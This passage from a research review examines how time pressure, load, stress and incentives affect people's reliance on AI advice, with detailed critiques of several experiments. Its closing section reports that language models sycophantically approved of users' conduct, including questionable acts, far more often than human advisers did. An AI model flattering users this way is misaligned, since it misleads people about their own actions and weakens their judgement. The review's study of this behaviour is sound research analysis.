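0.20 × (1 − *a*) − 0.05 × *a* = 0.20 − 0.25*a*

The requirement neither improves nor worsens decisions when the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. It improves them when the AI is less accurate than that, and when the AI is more accurate it makes them worse even if the extra time doesn't matter.

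In practice the clerk also gets through fewer claims, 80 in two hours compared with 120.

| | AI right 60% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first (120 claims) | 87.6 right, 32.4 wrong | 110.7 right, 9.3 wrong |
| Answer first (80 claims) | 62.4 right, 17.6 wrong | 70.8 right, 9.2 wrong |

With the more accurate AI, the requirement reduces the number of correct decisions by about 40 and prevents almost no mistakes. With the less accurate one, it reduces correct decisions by 25.2 and wrong ones by 14.8. If an undecided claim does neither good nor harm, the requirement is worthwhile with the less accurate AI when a wrong decision does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A wrong decision might do that much harm if a wrong refusal leads to a lawsuit, but not if the customer can ask again.

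The clerk can do better by spending the extra time only on claims the AI is likely to get wrong, an approach associated with a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues. Swaroop and colleagues report that the study found more time reduced anchoring on the AI's recommendation and let people use more of their own knowledge. Suppose the AI is right on 95 per cent of 80 routine claims but only half of 40 unusual ones, and the clerk can stay until all 120 are finished.

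| | Correct decisions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first on every claim | 100.8 | 120 |
| Answer first on every claim | 100.8 | 180 |
| Answer first on unusual claims only | 103.8 | 140 |

Requiring a first answer on every claim takes an extra hour and doesn't increase the number of correct decisions, because the gains on unusual claims cancel the losses on routine ones. Requiring it only on unusual claims takes 20 extra minutes and produces three more correct decisions, but this works only if someone can identify those claims in advance. If an AI system that assigns high confidence to its mistakes does the sorting, many unusual claims would be decided without a first answer.

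Leaving the choice to the clerk may not work well either. In *To Use or Not to Use*, an online experiment with 508 people, participants could wait for a generative AI tool or do without it. The researchers varied the delay, and participants sometimes gave up on the AI when it was worth waiting for and sometimes waited too long. They made similar misjudgements when the researchers varied how often the AI was wrong.

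## Reasoning problems solved with a chatbot under a thirty-second limit

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided when people saw advice, but people using a chatbot usually decide for themselves whether to ask. The preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, in which people could consult a chatbot or ignore it while they solved short reasoning problems. One of the experiments added a limit of 30 seconds per problem.

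Shaw and Nave wanted to study cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with little or no checking. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the example of a calculator, which does the sums while the person decides which sums to do and what the results mean. Shaw and Nave regard surrender as broader than automation bias because they see it as a general dependence on AI, not just a tendency to make certain errors. However, most of what they counted was overreliance.

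### A chatbot with hidden instructions

Participants solved seven problems based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the bat-and-ball problem. In another problem from the original test, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the test-taker must work out how long it takes to cover half the lake. Many people first think of 24 days, but the patch doubles on the last day, so the answer is 47. Shaw and Nave used reworded problems because many people already know the originals.

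The chatbot, a version of ChatGPT running GPT-4o, appeared in the survey alongside each problem, and participants could ask it as much as they liked. It had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. For the lily pad problem, it would have answered 47 or 24. The results therefore don't depend on how good GPT-4o was at reasoning.

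In Study 1, which had no time limit, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent of those it would answer correctly and 31.5 per cent of those it would answer wrongly.

The 71.0 per cent includes problems on which people never opened the chat, so the 25-point gain does not measure the effect of consulting the chatbot when it was right, although Wharton Executive Education describes it that way. People opened the chat only slightly more than half the time. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of the right answers and 79.8 per cent of the wrong ones. These figures imply that people solved about 93 per cent of problems after getting a right answer, 19 per cent after getting a wrong one, and 45 per cent when they didn't ask. Consulting the chatbot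 therefore helped much more when it was right, and hurt much more when it was wrong, than the headline figures show.

Overall, the chatbot raised people's accuracy from 45.8 to about 51 per cent, even though it was wrong about half the time. At these rates, a chatbot that was right on only 36 per cent of problems would have left their accuracy unchanged.

People's confidence rose more than their accuracy did when they used the chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident, so many of them probably didn't notice the mistakes. *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026) also reports that offloading work to AI made people's confidence a poorer guide to their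 accuracy.

### Thirty seconds per problem

Study 2 had 485 participants, most of them online and the rest in the laboratory. They had access to the chatbot on every problem except one, which came at a random point and which they solved alone. A 30-second countdown ran on every problem for 228 participants, and the other 257 had no time limit. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
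|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9 | 49.9 |
| Followed a right answer after opening it | 80.3 | 67.4 |
| Followed a wrong answer after opening it | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Solved the problem with the chatbot available | 51.9 | 38.9 |
| Solved the problem alone | 46.9 | 32.6 |

The limit clearly lowered accuracy. These figures don't show that it increased reliance on the chatbot, although Shaw and Nave had expected it to and some popular accounts say it did. Hurried people opened the chat slightly less often, and when they opened it, they followed both right and wrong answers less often. The drop was larger for right answers, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.102). In the countdown experiment, by contrast, pathologists seemed to rely on the AI more when hurried.

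The following rates cover only the problems on which someone chose to open the chat. If the time limit discouraged some people from asking, or led them to ask about different problems, the hurried and unhurried groups are no longer strictly comparable.

A better measure of reliance on the chatbot is the gap in accuracy between problems where it was set to give a right answer and those where it was set to give a wrong one. Problems were assigned at random, and the gap should widen if people rely on the chatbot more. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, the gap was 59.6 points without the limit (80.0 per cent minus 20.4) and 59.2 points with it (71.3 minus 12.1). Across all participants, after adjusting for chat use, Shaw and Nave found no sign that the limit changed the chatbot's effect on accuracy (p = 0.937), but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate change in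 either direction.

Shaw and Nave also conclude that the chatbot can protect people from the effects of time pressure when it is right. Under the limit, people who used it regularly and got right answers from it scored 71.3 per cent, compared with 46.9 per cent for people who worked alone. This comparison shows that right answers help, but not that they reduce the effect of the limit. When Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments, the limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on problems solved alone and on problems with a right answer available.

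The time limit reduced accuracy less among regular users of the chat than among people who opened it once or never. Regular users' accuracy fell by 8.7 points when right answers were available, while the others' fell by 17.5 points across all the problems they worked on with the chatbot available. But people chose how much to use the chat, and regular users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less, so they may have responded differently to the limit for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's help.

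### Rejecting a wrong answer without finding the right one

One of Shaw and Nave's results does seem to show more surrender under time pressure. In the pooled data, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer, with no time limit or special incentive, gave that answer about 76 per cent of the time. They rejected it and solved the problem about 18 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong about 6 per cent of the time. Under the limit, the shares were about 80, 6 and 14 per cent.

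The researchers report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender (odds ratio 3.19, p = 0.044). These odds compare following the chatbot's wrong answer with rejecting it and solving the problem, and exclude people who rejected it and then failed. The odds rose mainly because so few hurried people solved the problem after rejecting the chatbot's answer. The share who followed the chatbot rose by only about 4 points, rather than tripling.

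A hurried person may doubt an answer of 24 days but not have time to work out the correct answer, 47. The limit would then impair problem-solving without increasing deference. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88. The pooled figure of 80 per cent is higher than the 72.3 per cent in Study 2 itself, which suggests that the two analyses treated some cases differently, perhaps those in which time ran out.

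Calling a successful rejection "offloading" is also odd, because someone who ignores the chatbot and solves the problem alone has not offloaded anything. The definition fits someone who carefully checks a right answer before accepting it much better, but this measure covers only wrong answers.

### When the chatbot's mistake is also the first thing people think of

Whenever the chatbot was wrong, it gave the tempting wrong answer. A participant might already have believed that the answer to the lily pad problem was 24 days before asking the chatbot and seeing 24. That participant would count as having surrendered, even though the chatbot had not changed their answer.

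The Study 1 figures give a rough estimate of how often this happened. Out of every 100 wrong answers that people received, they followed about 80 and solved about 19 of the problems anyway. Alone, they would probably have solved about 46. The difference of about 27 correct answers would be negative consultations. In the other 53 cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong without it. This assumes that the problems they asked about were as hard for them as the rest, which seems roughly true, since they solved about 45 per cent of the problems they didn't ask about.

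The chatbot's agreement could still have done harm in those 53 cases, because a person who was wrong alone might otherwise have kept thinking. But the cases are weak evidence that people abandoned their own judgement. The results would have been more informative if the chatbot had sometimes given a wrong answer that few people would think of, such as 36 days. Anyone who gave that answer would almost certainly have taken it from the chatbot.

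The choice of wrong answers may also explain the pattern under the time limit. To follow a right answer, people usually had to give up the tempting one, and they did this 12.9 points less often when hurried. A wrong answer usually matched their first thought, and they followed it only 2.3 points less often when hurried. This explanation would fit the experiments by Cao, Gomez and Huang, in which hurried people tended to keep whichever answer came first. It is tentative, because the difference between 12.9 and 2.3 could be due to chance.

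Missed deadlines also make the results harder to interpret, because Shaw and Nave counted them as errors, a common practice with such tests. Someone who used the chatbot had to read the problem, type a question, read the reply and enter an answer within 30 seconds. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from people who knew what they wanted to answer but didn't finish.

### Paying for right answers and pointing out wrong ones

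In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tested whether people would rely on the chatbot more selectively if they had incentives for accuracy and feedback. They recruited 450 people online and set no time limit. For each correct answer, 238 of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery, and they saw after every problem whether their answer was right.

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
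|---|---|---|
| Followed a right answer after opening the chat | 87.6 | 92.2 |
| Rejected a wrong answer after opening the chat | 20.0 | 42.3 |
| Solved the problem, chatbot right | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Solved the problem, chatbot wrong | 30.7 | 45.5 |
| Solved the problem alone | 42.4 | 64.2 |

People with incentives and feedback rejected wrong answers about twice as often and followed right ones slightly more often. This is encouraging because many remedies for overreliance make people reject good advice along with bad. But people still followed 57.7 per cent of the wrong answers.

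Much of the improvement probably came from people solving the problems better, not from treating the chatbot differently. Accuracy rose by 21.8 points on the problem people solved alone, more than it rose on problems with the chatbot. With incentives and feedback, people solved 63.3 per cent of problems with the chatbot and 64.2 per cent without it, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time didn't help them. Without incentives and feedback, the chatbot raised accuracy from 42.4 to 49.6 per cent.

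Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 18.7 points among motivated people and 11.7 points among the others, compared with working alone. The drop was presumably larger for motivated people because they were right more often alone. Each person solved only one problem alone, so the difference could be chance.

If small rewards and feedback lead people to reject twice as many wrong answers, many of them must have been able to check the AI's advice before but hadn't bothered. Ability also mattered. In Study 1, people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, while people who trusted AI more were more likely to. Nobody in Study 3 had a deadline, so the experiment can't show whether rewards would help people who have only 30 seconds.

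Shaw and Nave always gave incentives and feedback together, so it isn't clear which worked. People may have tried harder because of the money. They may also have learned from the feedback that the chatbot was often wrong, or that these problems have tempting wrong answers. A company could copy the incentives fairly easily by checking a sample of decisions and rewarding accuracy. Feedback is harder to provide for decisions like the manager's, where people seldom learn whether they were right.

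### How load could affect learning when to trust an AI

People need to find out whether an AI system was right if they are to learn when to trust it, so Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, gave participants feedback and asked them after every trial how accurate they thought the AI was. Trust can change a good deal during a single session. In a deepfake-detection experiment described in *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, modelling indicated that participants' trust in the AI changed as they went along. Seeing the AI's advice straight away rather than after a first judgement made no difference to their performance.

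*How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (*Human Factors*, August 2026) reports evidence that cognitive load changes some of the ways people update their trust in AI but not others.

A simple learning rule shows why this matters. Suppose a person's trust in an AI system is a number from 0 to 100, and after each answer it moves part of the way towards 100 if the AI was right or towards 0 if it was wrong:

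new trust = old trust + rate × (outcome − old trust)

With a rate of 0.1, someone whose trust is 80 goes up to 82 after a right answer and down to 72 after a wrong one. If the AI is right half the time, their trust will eventually hover around 50, the right level for that accuracy.

If load halves the learning rate for both right and wrong answers, trust still ends up around 50 but takes about twice as long to get there. If load halves the rate only for wrong answers, because a busy person pays less attention to the AI's mistakes, trust settles at around 67 and the person overrates the AI for as long as the load lasts. If load halves the rate only for right answers, trust settles at around 33. More experience would correct trust in the first case but not in the other two. A study that measured only average trust after a few trials could easily confuse the three cases.

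People may also not update their beliefs about the AI at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) aims to distinguish this inertia from learning, using 7,200 trials by 240 people. In each trial, a person saw an AI's answer to a question about grammar, travel or an image, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. Cognitive load could plausibly increase inertia, since a person already thinking about the next task may not register the result of the last one.

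Load can also change how much people trust a system, and the direction seems to depend on what is at stake. Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) found that a heavier task load reduced trust in imperfect automation. In *Automation trust increases under high‑workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) suspected that trust fell because doing badly in that study had no serious consequences. In their own experiments, which involved risk, trust increased under high workload.

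In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, people got no feedback and could judge the chatbot only by comparing its answers with their own. This is a poor test when the chatbot's mistakes match people's first thoughts. Someone who thinks the lily pads take 24 days to cover half the lake will trust the chatbot more after it answers 24 and less after it answers 47. A time limit would make this worse because fewer people would work out that 47 is right. Similarly, a manager who is annoyed with Ben could start to trust a system because its summaries keep matching her opinion of him.

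### The trial registered in August 2026

Yunshu Cao (2026) has registered a trial, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, that should give a more direct answer about difficult tasks. It will test whether greater cognitive demands change how people respond to correct and incorrect AI recommendations. Cao plans to recruit about 300 people in China and 300 in the United States, aged 18 to 65, and give everyone eight reasoning and decision tasks, each with a recommendation. Some tasks will be easy and others difficult, and only some of the recommendations will be correct. The main outcome is whether people choose the correct answer, and the secondary outcome is how confident they are in their choice.

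The random assignment of correct and incorrect recommendations is a strength, because the gap in accuracy between them shows how much the AI influences people. If people could solve 80 per cent of the easy tasks and 40 per cent of the difficult ones alone, and copied the AI half the time on both, they would get 90 per cent of the easy tasks right with correct advice and 40 per cent with incorrect advice. On the difficult tasks, they would get 70 and 20 per cent right. The gap is 50 points in both cases, so a wider gap on the difficult tasks would mean that people relied on the AI more when the task was hard.

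It would be harder to say why, because the planned trial raises load by making the tasks themselves more difficult, and people have good reason to take more advice on questions they can't answer. Adding a memory task to the same problems would avoid this by raising load without changing how much people knew. The trial also doesn't include a deadline among its conditions, so it will not settle what a 30-second limit does. Cao expects to finish it by the end of February 2027.

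## Drone operators, emergency crews and people under pressure to perform

A 30-second limit makes people hurry but does not necessarily cause acute stress, and there is much less evidence on how acute stress affects reliance on AI advice. A brief search of preprints and medical research found no experiment that induced stress, confirmed it by measuring heart rate or cortisol, and then gave people AI advice. The closest evidence comes from soldiers playing the role of drone operators, online workers who could lose money for mistakes, and ambulance crews who described their work in interviews.

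### Four seconds to decide on an attack

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators. In each scenario, participants learned about a group of enemies and the risks to allies, civilians and infrastructure, then decided whether to attack. They had either 15 or 4 seconds. In half the trials, an AI system made a recommendation after participants had looked at the details but before they decided. They then saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

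In the easy scenarios, either an attack put no civilians at risk, or there were no enemies to attack or too much danger to civilians and infrastructure. In the morally hard scenarios, an attack would kill enemies but might also harm civilians, while holding fire might endanger allied troops. The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint that apparently reports the same experiment more fully, explains how the researchers chose the hard ones. Five officers rated 128 scenarios and found 55 morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one of them would.

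Salatino and colleagues expected participants to rely more on the AI with a 4-second limit than with a 15-second one, and to feel less responsible when they had the AI. Their results clearly support only the second expectation. Participants attacked in 95.8 per cent of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 1.8 per cent of those that clearly did not, and 60.3 per cent of the hard ones. The paper reports no effect of the AI or the time limit on these rates. Participants' average sense of responsibility was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 with the 15-second limit and 70.8 with the 4-second limit. The time limit mattered most in the hard scenarios, where the average fell from 73.8 to 70.3 under the shorter limit.

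Salatino and colleagues interpret the lower ratings under the short time limit as support for the view that time pressure increases cognitive load and may lead to overreliance. The ratings don't measure cognitive load or overreliance. A person given only four seconds has good reason to feel less responsible for the decision, whether or not they followed the AI.

The attack rates cannot show overreliance either, because advice to attack raises them and advice to hold fire lowers them. Suppose people deciding alone would attack in 60 per cent of hard scenarios, and the AI recommends attacking in half of the scenarios. If its advice raises the attack rate to 75 per cent in that half and lowers it to 45 per cent in the other, the overall rate is still 60 per cent, even though the advice has changed many decisions.

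*Split-Second Decisions* reports in its abstract that AI assistance made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, and that time pressure did not increase this effect. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong, but neither the abstract nor the conference paper states how often the AI was wrong, so readers cannot tell how sensible it was to trust it.

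The researchers suggest that moral decisions may withstand time pressure better than people had thought. This is possible, but the experiment was a weak test. The test statistics in the conference paper imply that the analysis of attack rates included only about 28 of the 36 participants. There were 60 hard trials but apparently only 15 hard scenarios, so participants probably saw each scenario four times. Someone who had already considered a scenario for 15 seconds could repeat their decision in 4 seconds. When time ran out, the program moved on to the next trial, so the decisions that people found hardest may be missing from the 4-second results.

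Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which a shorter deadline did make people worse at using automated advice. Participants assigning unmanned vehicles to missions noticed fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds per decision than when they had 25. Perhaps these errors took longer to spot than the obviously wrong suggestions in the drone game.

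Other military experiments suggest that AI advice matters less when people trust what they can see. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, participants chose whether to shoot, with or without an AI system that analysed what was in view. The AI had no significant influence on their choices in straightforward situations. By contrast, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which a robot's random feedback reduced accuracy by about 20 per cent. Participants were less confident in their first identification when it was wrong, and more likely to reverse it.

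### Advice that adds no facts

The morally hard scenarios and the question of whether Ben or Anna is more to blame have no correct answers to score against. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied how advice affects this kind of judgement. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser, a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. They then considered a war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill about 6 million people in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill about 4 million.

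The cadets first chose alone. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, and the cadets chose again. The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and they made a third choice.

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same for the robot (49 per cent) as for the human (48 per cent). Of those 30, 28 changed again after the second recommendation, and 16 ended up with their original choice.

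The advice told the cadets which deaths should matter most, without adding any facts about the war. This is close to what a dispute framing does when it makes lateness matter more than humiliation, so the experiment is some of the most relevant evidence for the manager's situation. However, no group answered three times without advice, and people who hear a recommendation and then face the same question again may feel they are supposed to change their answer. The experiment also did not vary stress or time pressure, so it cannot show whether either makes people easier to sway.

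The cadets' first change was unstable, as most of those who moved towards one recommendation moved again once they heard the opposite one. A manager who asks for a single summary never hears the other case, and is less likely to ask for it if she is in a hurry.

### Losing money for wrong answers

Performance pressure comes from having something to lose by doing badly. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) used money to create this pressure. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI system's prediction and answered again. The AI was 86 per cent accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

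One group believed that their pay was fixed. The other group learned that each mistake would cost them part of a possible bonus, 80 cents out of $2 on half the reviews (high stakes) and 10 cents out of $1 on the other half (low stakes). The researchers described the payment as a loss because people generally work harder to avoid losing money than to gain the same amount.

They measured how often people with a wrong first answer switched when the AI was right, where a higher figure means less underreliance. They also measured how often people with a right first answer kept it when the AI was wrong, where a higher figure means fewer negative consultations.

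In the first experiment, which had 85 participants, people with high stakes switched to right advice more often than people with fixed pay (p = 0.008). The two groups were about equally good at resisting wrong advice (p = 0.995). People with low stakes were worse than the fixed-pay group at resisting wrong advice (p = 0.013), and their use of right advice did not differ significantly.

The first version of the paper was subtitled "Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making", which fits only the high-stakes half of these results. Even there, the improvement was that people underrelied less on the AI, although the discussion section describes it as a reduction in overreliance. Final accuracy also barely differed, at 48 per cent with fixed pay and 49 per cent with performance pay, both close to chance.

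The effects were also tiny, about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 85 people, effects that small could hardly be statistically significant if each person counted once, so the researchers presumably treated every judgement as a separate observation, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They also rejected about three-quarters of submissions, for reasons such as failed attention checks, so the remaining participants were probably more careful than most people doing such tasks.

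Haduong and Smith suggest that people were less cautious with low stakes because they would keep some of the bonus even if they got everything wrong. With high stakes, anyone who made three mistakes lost the whole bonus, so a person with 48 per cent accuracy had only about a one in eight chance of keeping any of it over eight reviews. Someone who realised this might have given up, but participants got no feedback, so they may not have known how badly they were doing.

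### Explanations under pressure

Haduong and Smith repeated the experiment with 76 other people and highlighted the words in each review that had most affected the AI's prediction. High stakes no longer significantly increased switching to correct advice (p = 0.553). People with low stakes were again worse at resisting wrong advice than those with fixed pay (p = 0.009).

The researchers suspect that the explanations were too persuasive and cancelled out the benefits of pressure. Some of the highlighted words should not have persuaded anyone, such as "is", which the AI treated as a sign that a review was genuine. But the evidence that explanations changed the effect of pressure is weak. A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in another may differ only by chance, and the researchers did not find a significant effect of explanations in their statistical models.

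The revised paper, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, drops the claim of a general improvement. With 302 participants, it compares several kinds of pressure, including a bonus, a possible loss and a 30-second limit. Pressure helped in some combinations and did harm in others. People rushed under the time limit but deliberated longer when they could lose money, which may help explain why the two had different effects. The first version tested only a possible loss, and its results were also mixed.

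In the statistical models in the revised paper's appendix, more pressure was associated with less resistance to wrong advice (a coefficient of −0.043, p < 0.001) and slightly lower accuracy (−0.016, p = 0.007). Explanations were associated with larger drops in both, of 0.069 and 0.036 respectively. The models use a single number for pressure even though the experiment had several kinds, so the pressure coefficients are hard to interpret and don't show which kind accounts for the drops.

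The revised experiment also included explanations written by ChatGPT. The researchers asked it to explain in fewer than 50 words why a review was genuine, or why it was deceptive, so it had to justify a given verdict rather than reach its own. If that verdict was always the AI's prediction, as seems likely, ChatGPT wrote a fluent justification for every wrong prediction. A manager who asks an AI system why Ben deserves a warning makes the same kind of request.

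### Higher stakes and admitting ignorance

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the availability of AI advice and the stakes. Without added stakes, access to the advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points and reduced the share of questions on which people withheld judgement by about 16 percentage points. It also raised their confidence by 46 points.

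When people had something at stake, the advice raised their confidence by only about 36 points, but its effects on accuracy and on withholding judgement did not change significantly. Stakes thus made people less sure of answers reached with AI, but did not clearly protect them from its mistakes. If the same is true of a quarrel, a manager who worries about treating Ben unfairly might feel less certain about the summary and still act on it.

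Responsibility can also put people under pressure. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 survey by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of responsibility overrode managers' logical reasoning and made them rely on AI less appropriately. The survey relied on managers' own accounts of their behaviour rather than observation.

### What ambulance crews say they need

Emergency crews are much more likely than online workers to experience acute stress. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 9 paramedics and 16 emergency medical technicians in the United States for *From 911 to Hospital*. Interviews can show what crews want and worry about, but not how often they would follow wrong advice during an emergency.

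Participants described getting tunnel vision, focusing on the most urgent treatment and missing other information. They also said that under stress they fall back on their training and written protocols. This fits an earlier simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues, which Hou and colleagues describe. In that simulation, paramedics under high stress still carried out the well-rehearsed actions on a checklist, but their overall performance and communication got worse, and they remembered less about the case.

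Many of the tools that crews suggested would help with memory and routine work. They included tools to:

- transcribe what patients and colleagues say
- record when the crew takes each action
- keep track of the steps in a rarely used protocol
- calculate doses from details such as age and weight.

Crews also suggested that AI could help them interpret heart tracings and make diagnoses. In these tasks, a wrong answer from the AI could more easily replace their own judgement than an error from a dose calculator, because a partner can check the dose calculation.

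Nineteen of the 25 participants worried that AI would be inaccurate or make things up, and 15 worried that it would add to their load or disrupt their attention. Nine were concerned about overreliance and loss of skills, especially among less experienced colleagues. Four thought that using AI could take too long, particularly if they had to check its answers against another source. One paramedic pointed out that they would still be liable if the AI recommended the wrong protocol.

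Simply warning emergency crews to "check the AI" is inadequate, because checking takes attention they lack. At present, crews rarely use AI during a call. Those who use it for work mostly do so to write reports or read up on a condition after the call, when they have time to notice mistakes.

Crews also receive misleading descriptions before they reach the patient. Nineteen participants said that information becomes distorted on its way from the caller through the dispatcher to the ambulance. One participant said that "injury major" in one dispatch system can mean anything from a hurt toe to an amputation, and that they had arrived at several calls for abdominal pain to find the patient in cardiac arrest.

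An AI summary based on the dispatch notes would repeat these errors. It might also make them more convincing by turning a vague label into a coherent story about abdominal pain. A crew with tunnel vision could then take longer to recognise the cardiac arrest. Hou and colleagues did not test this, but the risk is a good reason to show crews the caller's own words next to any summary.

### Heart rate, skin conductance and fatigue

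*Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) used a wristband to record participants' heart rate and skin conductance as they worked with or without Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Neither measure differed significantly between the two conditions, which gives no sign that using Copilot was itself stressful or calming. Because the study did not first put participants under stress, it does not show how stressed people use advice.

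Fatigue may better describe the condition of a manager at the end of a ten-hour day. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes people searching for undersea threats with an imperfect automated aid. As they tired, they trusted the aid less but used it about as much, so asking them only about their trust would have given a misleading picture of what they did. They accepted about 25 per cent of the aid's wrong cues and rejected about 20 per cent of its right ones.

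### Why stress could push either way

Stress may narrow attention to whatever seems most important, which could cause either overreliance or underreliance on AI advice, depending on where attention goes. A paramedic focused on a large recommendation on a monitor might follow it and overlook the patient's unusual symptoms. One who is trying to stop heavy bleeding might not see the recommendation at all.

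Stressed people may also want to settle a question quickly because uncertainty is unpleasant. Consistent with this, the students threatened with electric shocks in the 1987 experiment often answered before they had considered every option. Accepting an early AI recommendation is a quick way to finish, but people who have already made up their minds can finish fastest by ignoring the AI. Hurried people in the experiments by Cao, Gomez and Huang seemed to do this, although their hurry came from a deadline.

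Fear of making a serious mistake can also make people more careful. Hou and colleagues describe research suggesting that stress can help people pay attention when they feel able to cope, but tends to impair working memory when they do not. Under stress, an experienced paramedic might therefore check an AI's suggestion more thoroughly, while a new colleague checks it less. Extra care does not always improve decisions, because people who are afraid of being misled may also reject good advice.

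An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could put half the participants through the Trier Social Stress Test and the others through the version without a committee, then measure cortisol and heart rate to confirm that their stress levels differed. All participants would then decide a set of cases with AI recommendations, half of which would be wrong, and could open documents to check the recommendations. Some would see each recommendation before answering, and others only after giving an initial answer.

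If stress makes people want to finish quickly, stressed participants should follow the AI more when its recommendation comes first and less when they have already answered. If it makes them vigilant, they should open more documents and reject more wrong advice in both orders. If it narrows their attention, moving the recommendation from the centre of the screen to the edge should affect them more than it affects calm participants.

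Researchers could add stress in the same way to the experiment with two summaries of the quarrel, one blaming Ben and the other blaming Anna. If the choice of summary shifted the blame more among stressed participants than among the others, that would be evidence that stress makes people more likely to adopt an AI system's account of who is at fault.

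## Personal quarrels described to a chatbot

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports an experiment close to the one with two summaries, though without the stress. The researchers gave people one of two opposing replies about a quarrel and then asked them how far they had been in the right. Because the study was about sycophancy, one reply always took the side of the person asking.

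That person was a party to the quarrel, while the manager has to judge between two other people. But a sycophantic summary could similarly make her annoyance with Ben seem justified.

### Eleven models and the judgement of strangers

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often AI models approve of what users have done or plan to do. They gave 11 models three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and 6,560 statements about questionable actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

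The paper's main result is that the models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, though it is easy to misread as a relative increase. An earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), lists the rates for each model. On requests for advice, human advisers approved 39 per cent of the time and the models about 87 per cent on average. That is a gap of 48 points, so the models approved more than twice as often.

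These rates cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The researchers excluded the rest, which were 57 to 86 per cent of each model's replies and 69 per cent of the human ones. When they counted every reply, nine of the eleven models still gave explicit approval more often than people did.

On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The human rate was zero because the researchers had picked only posts on which the most popular comment blamed the writer. A second group of readers would surely have excused a few of them, so the true gap is probably smaller, although Cheng and colleagues report that the result held when they compared the models' judgements with those of paid online workers. The models also approved of 47 per cent of the questionable actions, with rates from 22 per cent for a Qwen model to 71 per cent for DeepSeek's.

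The tests took place between March and August 2025, so they don't show how sycophantic today's models are. The human advisers were strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists. They had no friendship to protect, whereas a friend might approve as readily as a chatbot does.

### Two replies to a Christmas quarrel

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the Reddit forum. In one, the narrator's wife is six weeks pregnant. At a Christmas gathering at his brother's house, the narrator quietly tells his parents about the pregnancy, and later his siblings, who have become suspicious. He asks them to keep it secret. The brother tells his own wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, and she cries for the rest of Christmas.

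Each participant read either an approving reply or a blaming one. The approving reply was GPT-4o's own answer, lightly edited. For the blaming reply, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite that answer to follow the argument of the Reddit commenter who had blamed the narrator. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues includes both replies.

| | Approving reply | Blaming reply |
|---|---|---|
| What the quarrel is about | A natural wish to share happy news | When and where the narrator shared it |
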